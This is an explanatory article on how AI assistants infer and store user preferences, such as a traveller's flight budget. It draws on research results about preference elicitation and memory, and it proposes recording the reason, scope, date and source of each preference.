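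Giving two of the agents the shopper's history didn't fix this. The paper calls the gains minimal, but its results table shows that both agents were less accurate with the history in all three kinds of shop. Describing example items more fully worked better, raising GPT-4.1 mini's average accuracy from 36% to 46%. Language models played the shoppers and identified, with some errors, which features each agent had mentioned, so the exact scores matter less than the large drop when shoppers started with incomplete preferences.

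People can usually discuss price when asked, so an assistant can reasonably ask the traveller about her budget. She may find it harder to say whether she would enjoy a direct flight if she has never taken one, so the assistant could describe both journeys in full, including the hours she would save, and suggest trying the direct one when her employer is paying.

CoShop doesn't distinguish constraints from preferences. It counts "at most $50" as a preference about price, whether the shopper has only $50 or dislikes spending more. An agent could therefore learn her price limit exactly without learning what she would buy if she had more money.

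### Keeping the reason with the preference

After the traveller explains her bookings, the assistant should store enough of the explanation to use it properly later. "Prefers cheap flights" leaves out most of what she said. A better record would add four details.

| Detail | Example | Mistake it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Couldn't spend more than $150 | Treating the bookings as a sign of thrift |
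| Scope | Flights she pays for herself | Applying the limit to trips her employer pays for |
| Date | Last confirmed in March | Keeping the limit after her income has risen |
| Source | She said so while booking | Treating a guess, or the agent's own bookings, as her word |

No published experiment seems to have tested all four together, but there is evidence about some of them. Telling models to preserve hedges and sources during extraction made them much less likely to store someone else's claim as the user's own. Adding dates made no measurable difference in Nakayashiki's experiments. A date is probably useful mainly as a reminder to ask again, for instance when the traveller mentions a new job.

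Recording the scope and reason helps only if the model uses them. In the *HabitusMem* tests, agents sometimes ignored qualifications that their memories had recorded correctly. RP-Reasoner, which checks a preference against the wording of the request, could help with this.

More direct evidence supports storing preferences in words that a user can read. In *Inferring the Unspoken*, Xu, Yang and colleagues tested whether agents could learn household habits, such as where someone keeps her food, from three demonstrations. The agents either planned a new task straight from the demonstrations or first wrote down the preference they had inferred. The researchers measured error as the number of steps they would have to add, remove or replace to correct the plan.

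For habits about where things go and how to handle them, GPT-5.5's average error fell from 6.07 to 2.41 when it wrote the preference down first. When the researchers gave it the true preference, the error fell to 0.14. Most of the remaining mistakes therefore came from inferring the wrong preference, which a user could correct by editing one sentence. Writing the preference down didn't help EILEV, a specialised video model.

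These demonstrations came from simulated people whose habits reflected preferences by design. In a real kitchen, someone might leave apples on the table because the fridge is full. An agent could write "prefers apples on the table", follow that sentence and still be wrong once the fridge has room. The resident could spot the mistake if the agent showed her the sentence and the reason for it.

A stored budget also needs protection from misuse. When Priyanshu and colleagues tested agents, even asking for the most comfortable option didn't remove the price gap between rich and poor users. An agent that knows the traveller can now spend $400 might start recommending $390 flights. Her record should therefore list the $400 as a spending limit for business trips and her preference for direct flights as a separate entry, so that she can correct either one without changing the other.
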